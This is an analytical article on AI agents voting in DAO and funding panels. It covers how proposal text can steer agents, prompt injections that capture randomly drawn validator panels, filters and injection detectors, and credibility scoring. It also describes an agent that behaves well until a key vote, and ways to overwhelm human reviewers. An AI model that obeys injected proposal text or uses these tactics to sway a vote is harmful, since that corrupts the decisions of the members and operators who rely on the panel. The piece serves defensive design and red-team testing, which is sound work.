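Different priorities can protect a vote or help a manipulator only if they lead the agents to vote differently. If the budget, safety and growth agents all approve nearly everything, the operator effectively has one voter instead of three.

Records of past votes contain plenty that could encourage an agent to approve. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) studied 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on the voting platform Snapshot between 2020 and 2023. People cast nearly all of those votes, before AI voting agents were common. Four language models, versions of Llama and GPT-4o, read the proposals and reported whether the text steered readers towards a particular vote. The models found no such cue in 53% to 73% of proposals. When a model did find one, the cue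 favoured approval at least 99.8% of the time.

This finding is about how people write proposals. It doesn't show that the models would vote yes, and the researchers deliberately avoided using the models as voters because the order of the options might sway them. Still, it suggests that if a proposal's text steers the agents on a panel at all, it will almost always steer them towards approval, whatever their priorities.

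In the voting records, options that the proposal's author had voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. The advantage was smaller for options that approved the proposal (27.1 points) and for those listed first (7.7 points). The author's own tokens explain only part of the advantage for options the author had voted for. Among proposals where both the author and others had voted, that advantage fell from 45.6 to 29.7 points once the researchers removed the author's tokens.

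Authors may propose what members already want, so these figures don't prove that anyone followed the author's lead. But Snapshot normally shows the author's vote and the running tally while voting is open. If agents treat either as evidence, the author can push them in the same direction, whether their priority is the budget or safety.

The growth-maximising agent that Capponi and colleagues built matched the real outcome on 99.1% of two-option proposals that called for a change, but on 63.7% of those that did not. The gap could come from a habit of approving proposals. It could also come from harder questions in the second group, since human voters' agreement with the outcome also fell, from 94.3% to 61.2%. We can't distinguish between these explanations using agreement rates alone, because they don't show how often the agent voted yes.

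### Agents that stand in for particular people

Better evidence on whether instructions change votes comes from experiments in which models imitate real voters. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used six language models to create more than 50,000 AI voters across 363 elections. Each AI voter received a description of a real person, which could include their age, education, political interests, the kinds of projects they supported and what they wanted from the result. The researchers then compared the AI's choices with the person's own.

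In US presidential elections with two options, the agents' choices matched those of the people they represented 84.5% of the time. In a vote on how to spend a public budget in the Swiss city of Aarau, they matched about 28% of the time on a trial ballot with five projects and about 6% of the time on the real ballot with 33. Agents can therefore reflect a person's broad political side fairly well but represent that person badly on a detailed ballot.

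Leaving the person's project preferences out of the description reduced the match by 18.1%, compared with only 3.5% for political interests. The choice of model mattered less than project preferences, with the best language model, GPT-4o mini, 7.85% ahead of the weakest, Llama 3 8B. An operator who wants agents to vote differently should probably give them specific priorities about the matter at hand, because a general political identity may change little.

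These figures measure how faithfully an agent copies a person, not how much agents differ from one another. Llama 3 8B, for example, imitated different people but kept choosing from a small set of projects, so its ballots varied little. Agents built on the same model can also make the same mistakes despite having different instructions. In Amazon's test of product facts, one model's errors under three prompts were more alike than errors from different model families.

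Training an agent on someone's past choices may work better than describing that person. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes, the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero further trained six models on some of these choices and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the remaining choices better than a rule that assumed people always back policies from the candidate on their own political side, so they had picked up priorities beyond party loyalty.

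An operator can test a panel by having it vote on a set of old proposals, changing first only the agents' instructions and then only their base models, and counting how many votes change each time. Adding a false claim about cost to some of the proposals would show whether the safety agent ignores it. If that agent changes its vote as often as the budget agent does, their separate priorities have no effect in practice.

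### The ballot as a lever

Majumdar and colleagues also found that AI voters' choices depend on the ballot format. They compared ballots on which a voter picks one project, approves several, or spreads points among them. People's preferences were 97.1% consistent across formats, while those of four language models were only 71% to 76% consistent. A proposer who chooses the format may therefore be able to change the agents' votes without changing the proposal or giving them new information.

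The rule for counting the votes had a large effect too. One method funded the most popular projects until the money ran out. Another, called equal shares, divided the budget equally among the voters and spent each voter's share only on projects that voter supported. The projects chosen by AI voters matched those chosen by people much more closely under equal shares, and the match was still closer when the researchers compared the same number of winning projects. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to win even when some ballots are wrong.

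Nobody attacked these elections, but the method would also change what a manipulator could gain. If the three agents guarding the 99-unit budget each controlled 33 units, winning over one agent would put 33 units at risk, and winning over two would put 66. Under majority rule, two agents are enough to give away all 99. Equal shares would also stop the series of proposals that left the programmes with three units, because no two agents could vote away the third's share.

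## How should a vote be designed so that diversity helps?

Equal shares limit how much a manipulator gains by winning over one or two agents. An operator can also make agents harder to win over, or make a bad decision easier to reverse. GenLayer tries to do both by picking validators at random, asking each to clean its input in its own way, and letting anyone appeal.

### Drawing the voters at random

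GenLayer gives each new case to five validators, and at least three must agree. GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* explains that a verifiable random function picks the five. Outsiders can't predict its result, but it comes with a proof that anyone can check. According to GenLayer, the validators also encrypt their votes and reveal them later, which makes it hard for one to copy another's vote.

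Suppose a text always fools 30% of the validators in a large pool and never fools the rest. It captures a panel of five when at least three members come from that 30%, which has a probability of

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

or about 16%. The same calculation for a text that fools 60% of the pool gives 68%.

The binomial formula also applies here, even if the models' weaknesses aren't independent, because the random draw gives each seat the same independent chance of going to a vulnerable validator. The operator needs to know only what fraction of the pool a single text can fool. A universal attack fools the whole pool, so the draw gives no protection against it.

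That share depends on how many validators run each model, so a long list of models can be misleading. If 60% of validators run the same cheap model, a text that fools only that model captures 68% of panels, even if the other 40% each run a different one.

GenLayer could encourage such crowding because it rewards validators for voting with the majority and penalizes them for voting against it. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* (2026) suggests that a validator in a large appeal should run its most powerful model, because that model is most likely to agree with the majority. Many validators would then probably choose the same few models. A validator that noticed an injection the other four missed would also lose money for voting correctly, unless a later appeal corrected the result.

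GenLayer has considered having its foundation pay extra for rarely used models or subsidise particular set-ups. But in January 2026 the team was still working out the mathematics needed to measure how correlated the models are.

A simple alternative is to let each base model fill at most one of the five seats. A text that fools only the popular model then wins one vote. This limit requires knowing which model each validator runs. GenLayer wants validators to report that themselves, and some might lie to get a seat.

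Random selection also gives the manipulator a new panel with every submission. A text with a 16% chance of capturing any one panel has a 51% chance of capturing at least one in four tries. A panel that rejects a text will usually reject it again, so an operator who draws panels at random should send near-identical proposals back to the same panel, or charge for each attempt.

### Appeals to a larger panel

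GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes a system in which anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal by posting a bond, which is a deposit they may lose. New validators decide whether the case should be re-evaluated. If so, a new leader re-evaluates it, and the original and new validators review the result together. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, up to about 1,000.

The table shows how panel size affects capture. It uses odd numbers close to each doubling to avoid ties.

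| Validators | Text fools 30% of the pool | Text fools 60% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 75.3% |
| 23 | 2.1% | 83.6% |

Appeals work well when the manipulator won only because of a lucky first draw of validators. If the text fools 30% of the pool and the manipulator's opponents appeal every loss once, the manipulator's overall chance of winning falls from 16% to about 1% with 11 new validators, or to about 5% if six join the original five. These figures leave out the preliminary decision on whether to reopen the case. GenLayer's documentation describes the larger group both ways, and the choice matters because validators that the text has already fooled will probably vote the same way again.

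If the manipulator's text fools 60% of the pool, the manipulator benefits from appealing. One appeal after losing the first vote raises the manipulator's overall chance of winning from 68% to between 83% and 92%, provided the opponents don't appeal in turn. If they do, the panel keeps growing until the manipulator almost certainly wins. Appeals bring the result closer to what most of the pool would decide, so they help only if most of the pool resists the attack.

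Appellants can also see which validators took part and how they have voted in the past. GenLayer suggests that an honest appellant could run a strong model privately and appeal when its answer differs from the panel's. A manipulator could use the same records to spot a panel with unusually resistant models and appeal in the hope of getting a less resistant one.

### Cleaning each agent's input differently

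GenLayer defends against universal attacks with greyboxing, which means changing the input before the model reads it. A validator can paraphrase the text or split it into different tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. It can also measure perplexity, which is how improbable a sequence of words is according to a model, and reject text that scores too high. Each validator should choose its own settings.

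These methods suit attacks that depend on exact characters. Paraphrasing would probably break an optimised string like the ones Hofer and colleagues made, and a perplexity filter could flag it because gibberish has high perplexity. The built-in text filters described in GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation* are simpler. They remove invisible zero-width characters and standardise spaces and letter forms, which might have stopped the hidden message in Hall's experiment, depending on the characters he used.

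Readable attacks are much harder to remove, because a good paraphrase of "three large investors support this proposal" still contains the false claim. GenLayer also advises developers to avoid passing users' free text to the model, but a proposal is free text that every voter has to read.

Different filters can still help against a text that would fool every unfiltered model. Suppose each validator's filter stops such a text 70% of the time, independently of the others. The text then fools a majority of a five-member panel 16% of the time. If all five validators use the same filter, it stops the text for all of them or for none, so the manipulator succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who can test drafts on the shared filter will do better. GenLayer warns that attackers can target its bundled presets, and makes each validator responsible for its own protection.

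In *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*, GenLayer concedes that universal injections have broken all language models in the past and may do so again. It expects filters to make such attacks "exponentially more difficult". Like its similar claim about diverse models, this holds only if failures are independent, but busy validators may well use the default filters and so share the same weaknesses.

### Detecting injections and counting the votes

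Gudiño-Rosero tested a more elaborate defence using a 2023 experiment in Britain. In that experiment, small groups wrote opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and a language model summarised each group's consensus. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion with an injection and checked whether the summary's position (agree, disagree or ambiguous) changed. In this test, a model combines people's opinions and no agents vote, but the manipulator's aim is similar.

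Closely divided groups were the easiest to manipulate. Injections in favour of a policy changed 79% of ambiguous summaries to agreement, compared with 58% of summaries that had reported disagreement. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, fake experts or invented statistics.

The defence has three layers:

1. A detector, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, reads each opinion and replaces any suspected injection with a note that the opinion was deleted.
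2. A classifier labels each remaining opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and a language model reduces the person's reasons to bullet points.
3. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained by rewarding correct tallies, lists each person's position, works out the majority and only then writes the summary.

| Defence | Summaries whose position changed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
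| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| All three layers | 20.2% |
| As above, with a calculator in place of the training | 29.6% |

The full defence neutralised the injection and restored the majority's position in more than 70% of cases. But even with no attack, the defended model gave a different result from the undefended one about 15% of the time.

The detector caught 99.3% of injections and deleted no genuine opinions, but lowered the failure rate by only about 10 percentage points. Most of the remaining failures can't be explained by the model obeying injected text, because the detector had removed almost all of it. The model was bad at counting opinions, and the largest improvement came from teaching it to count. A panel can easily avoid this problem by having each agent return a plain yes or no and using ordinary software to add up the votes.

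The detector's result may not carry over to proposals, because proposals are full of requests and requirements, while the experiment's participants had no reason to write anything that looked like a command. Deleting a suspicious proposal also cancels the vote, whereas deleting one of five opinions leaves four. A manipulator could therefore block a rival's proposal by getting suspicious text into it, perhaps through a document the proposal quotes.

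Gudiño-Rosero tested 40 readable injection texts and used only Llama 3.1 8B for the full defence. He also notes that attackers will study any published detector and write texts that evade it. If every agent on a panel relies on the same detector, one such text reaches all of them. Gudiño-Rosero therefore proposes keeping the model that writes the bullet points private, or picking it at random each time. GenLayer picks its validators at random for much the same reason.

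### Giving reliable agents more weight

An operator can also learn which agents to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave each agent a score between 0 and 1 and updated it after every question:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η sets how fast scores change, the contribution is the agent's share of the group's answer, and the reward runs from −1 for a bad answer to 1 for a good one. If η is 0.5, the score of an agent that contributed 40% of a completely wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Another model, the coordinator, then combines the agents' answers, taking their scores into account.

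In the main tests, three of the five agents tried to mislead the group by adding subtle errors. The scores still raised accuracy in most cases. Compared with the same coordinator without scores, accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 23% to about 43% for groups built on a small Llama model, and from 65% to 75.5% for groups built on Qwen2.5. An ordinary majority vote is unreliable when most members are hostile, which gives the scores an advantage. On arithmetic, however, majority voting beat the scores, partly because some hostile agents switched to the correct answer during the discussion.

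The method depends on an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, to decide whether the group's answer was good and which agents deserve credit. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with a small Llama model, the Qwen groups' accuracy fell by 54%. On programming questions that even GPT-4o mini judged badly, a single agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion, while the scored groups were right at most 16% of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might do better by answering the questions itself.

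For most votes, nobody can tell soon afterwards whether the decision was right. A grant may take years to succeed or fail, and by then the operator will have replaced the models several times. It would be easy to score agents on how often they agree with the majority, but this would lower the score of an agent that was the only one to notice an attack.

Credibility scores work best against a member that misbehaves all the time. A manipulator could instead have an agent behave well until an important vote. With η at 0.5, the score of an agent that contributes a fifth of each correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.97 in seven rounds. Misbehaving once then lowers its score by only a tenth, so the agent remains influential.

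Weighting also does little to stop a planted text that fools honest agents for the first time, and it can reduce the number of agents the manipulator has to fool. If five agents have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the first two hold more than half the weight, so the manipulator has to fool only two agents instead of three. Giving those two more weight is worthwhile if they resist manipulation especially well, but accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they do.

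### An open market checked by a human jury

Buterin's open market of models also relies on a human jury, which checks a sample of the results. Deep Funding, a programme that divides money among open-source software projects, works this way. Gitcoin, which funds such projects, reports that Buterin provided the first $250,000, including $40,000 for the model that best matched the jury's spot checks and $40,000 for the best open-source models.

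*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a later round with $350,000 to allocate, in which model builders trade on predictions of how highly expert judges would value each project. Builders profit if their trades move the price closer to the judges' valuations and lose money if they move it further away. The judges don't have to assess every project, because a builder who can't tell which ones they will check has a reason to predict all of them well.

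This has two advantages over a fixed panel. If a new attack fools every existing model, an outsider can profit by entering a model that resists it. And some attacks that fool every model, such as a command in invisible text or a polished but absurd claim, won't fool a person.

But the strength of this incentive depends on how often decisions are checked. Suppose the jury checks 5% of decisions and a builder caught giving a dishonest answer loses $10,000. The expected loss is $500, so a bribe above that could buy a false prediction. At the same rate of checking, the penalty would have to be $2 million to deter a $100,000 bribe. It is cheaper to check every large payment and randomly sample only the small ones.

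When attacks are rare, builders also have little incentive to make their models harder to fool. If one proposal in 1,000 contains an attack and the jury checks 5% of proposals at random, it will see an attack about once in 20,000 proposals. Builders would then earn almost nothing for this work and would sensibly spend their effort on ordinary accuracy. An operator could change this by planting harmless test attacks among the proposals the jury scores.

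The market may also produce less diversity than Buterin hopes. Builders who all try to predict the same jury could end up with similar models, much as GenLayer's validators have reason to choose whatever model the majority uses. A manipulator who learns what the jury likes could write proposals that appeal to both the jury and the models.

*Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of how Deep Funding collects its human judgements, reports that the first phase produced only about 650 comparisons and that the organisers had problems with jurors' incentives. Its author also built an AI weighting model to help jurors vote. This saves time, but jurors who follow the AI's suggestions are no longer much of an outside check. In the later round, anyone with a registered Ethereum name can evaluate, but a committee of experts decides which judgements count, so a manipulator might target the committee.

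People stay more independent if they decide before they see the machine's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording their judgement before they see it, and slipping known errors into their work to measure how many they catch. It also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a system with how often the system is wrong, since reviewers who never overrule a system known to make mistakes probably aren't checking it.

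### Referring disagreements to people

A panel can also decline to decide. GenLayer may mark a case "Undetermined" when its validators reach no consensus, and other systems could pass such cases to people. Disagreement can warn of an attack, though it reveals some attacks much better than others.

In the earlier example, seven agents would all reject a bad proposal without manipulation, but a text fools each of them 30% of the time. The panel could approve automatically with six or seven yes votes, reject automatically with none or one, and refer everything else to people. If the agents fail independently, the manipulator wins automatic approval only 0.4% of the time, but people have to review 67% of the attacked proposals.

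If 20% of attacks are universal, people have to review only 17% of the attacked proposals, but the manipulator still wins automatic approval 20% of the time, because universal attacks produce unanimous votes, which don't go to reviewers. People should therefore check some unanimous approvals too. If they check a quarter of them before any money moves and recognise every attack, the manipulator's success rate falls from 20% to 15%.

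Agents can also refer a case when they are individually unsure, as Buterin's personal agents would. This wouldn't catch a convincing false article, since the models in Shah and Ozgur's test remained confident in their wrong answers. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply from the project BeTrueCore, would give the vote back to people and keep it private with cryptography. That removes prompt injection from the final decision, but it doesn't by itself give people time to read hundreds of proposals, which was one reason for using agents.

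Every referral also takes time, and a manipulator may want the delay. Someone who profits from an unrepaired security flaw can delay the repair just by splitting the panel, which independent failures do two times out of three in the example above. A manipulator could also submit dozens of borderline proposals to exhaust the reviewers, then add the one that matters when the reviewers are in a hurry.

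GenLayer's appeals are open to similar abuse. Going from five validators to 1,000 takes about eight doublings, and each one adds a wait. Bonds make this expensive, since an appellant who is wrong may lose the deposit. But the honest side also has to fund a bond, and an appeal can fail if nobody pays enough to process it.

Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for Ethereum, faced the same problem with disputes about its records. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that if disputes were free, anyone could extend the wait for a withdrawal from 7 days to 14, so validators have to post a large deposit. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* adds a fixed time limit for settling disputes. Both measures could work for a panel, although penalising the loser may be less fair there. Arbitrum's disputes have a single correct answer that a computer can establish, while the loser of a dispute about a grant may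 have held a reasonable minority view.

The operator must also decide what happens while people deliberate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions a system may take without waiting. A treasury could pay the first small instalment of a disputed grant and hold the rest. For a disputed security fix, it could pause the affected contract for a day, with the pause ending automatically unless people extend it. With such rules, the manipulator can still cause a short delay.

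### Attacking the panel before someone else does

None of these calculations can tell an operator how a particular panel will behave. The operator has to attack it. A useful test would go as follows:

1. Collect past proposals, including some close votes, and have the panel vote on each several times without an attack. This shows how often agents change their votes by chance.
2. Give an attacker, either a person or a language model, a fixed number of drafts per proposal. After each draft, show the attacker how every agent voted and allow another revision. Include attempts to block good proposals as well as to pass bad ones.
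3. Repeat the exercise with an attacker who can practise only on public models and must submit one final text. The difference shows how much protection the panel gets from keeping its members secret.
4. For every text, record which agents changed their votes and whether the result changed.
5. Attack the best single agent with the same number of drafts, refined against that agent. Choose it using separate proposals, so that it doesn't look good by luck.

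The attacker in a test should target the whole panel, because texts tuned to one member can make the panel look safer than it is. The test should also include the filters, searches, appeals and human reviews that the real vote will use. It should count how many good proposals these measures block or delay, since a panel that refers every proposal to people will look very secure.

Suppose five agents each change their vote in response to 20% of the final texts. If they failed independently, a majority would change their votes in response to 5.8% of the texts. If the test shows 17% instead, their failures overlap so much that the panel is barely safer than a single agent. The operator could use the records to find which groups of three often fail on the same texts, and so which agent to replace first. After replacing it, the operator has to run the attack again, because the old texts were fitted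 to the old panel.

The test needs many separate proposals. If the attacker never succeeds in 60 independent cases, the true capture rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases. Small variations on one text aren't independent, since they will probably all work or all fail.

An update to one model can change which agents fail together, even if it improves that model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which proposes similar measurements for software security, recommends repeating them whenever an operator changes a model, its vendor or its further training. For a voting panel, a new prompt or filter is also a good reason to repeat them. The operator should keep the test texts secret and replace them regularly, because anyone who obtains them can look for an attack they don't cover.

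Five agents from five companies may still fail in the same ways, although counting vendors would be a far easier rule to apply. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training methods, tools and context, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing vendors mainly changes the training methods and perhaps the ancestry. The paper predicts that vendor names will be a poor guide to shared failures, but it hasn't tested this. Kohli's results are consistent with the prediction, since the two judges whose errors were most alike came from Anthropic and Google.

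The number of vendors also doesn't show whether the agents share tools. If five agents from five companies adopt the same filter and search engine, the panel still has five vendors, but one text that passes the filter or one false page at the top of the search results can now reach every agent.
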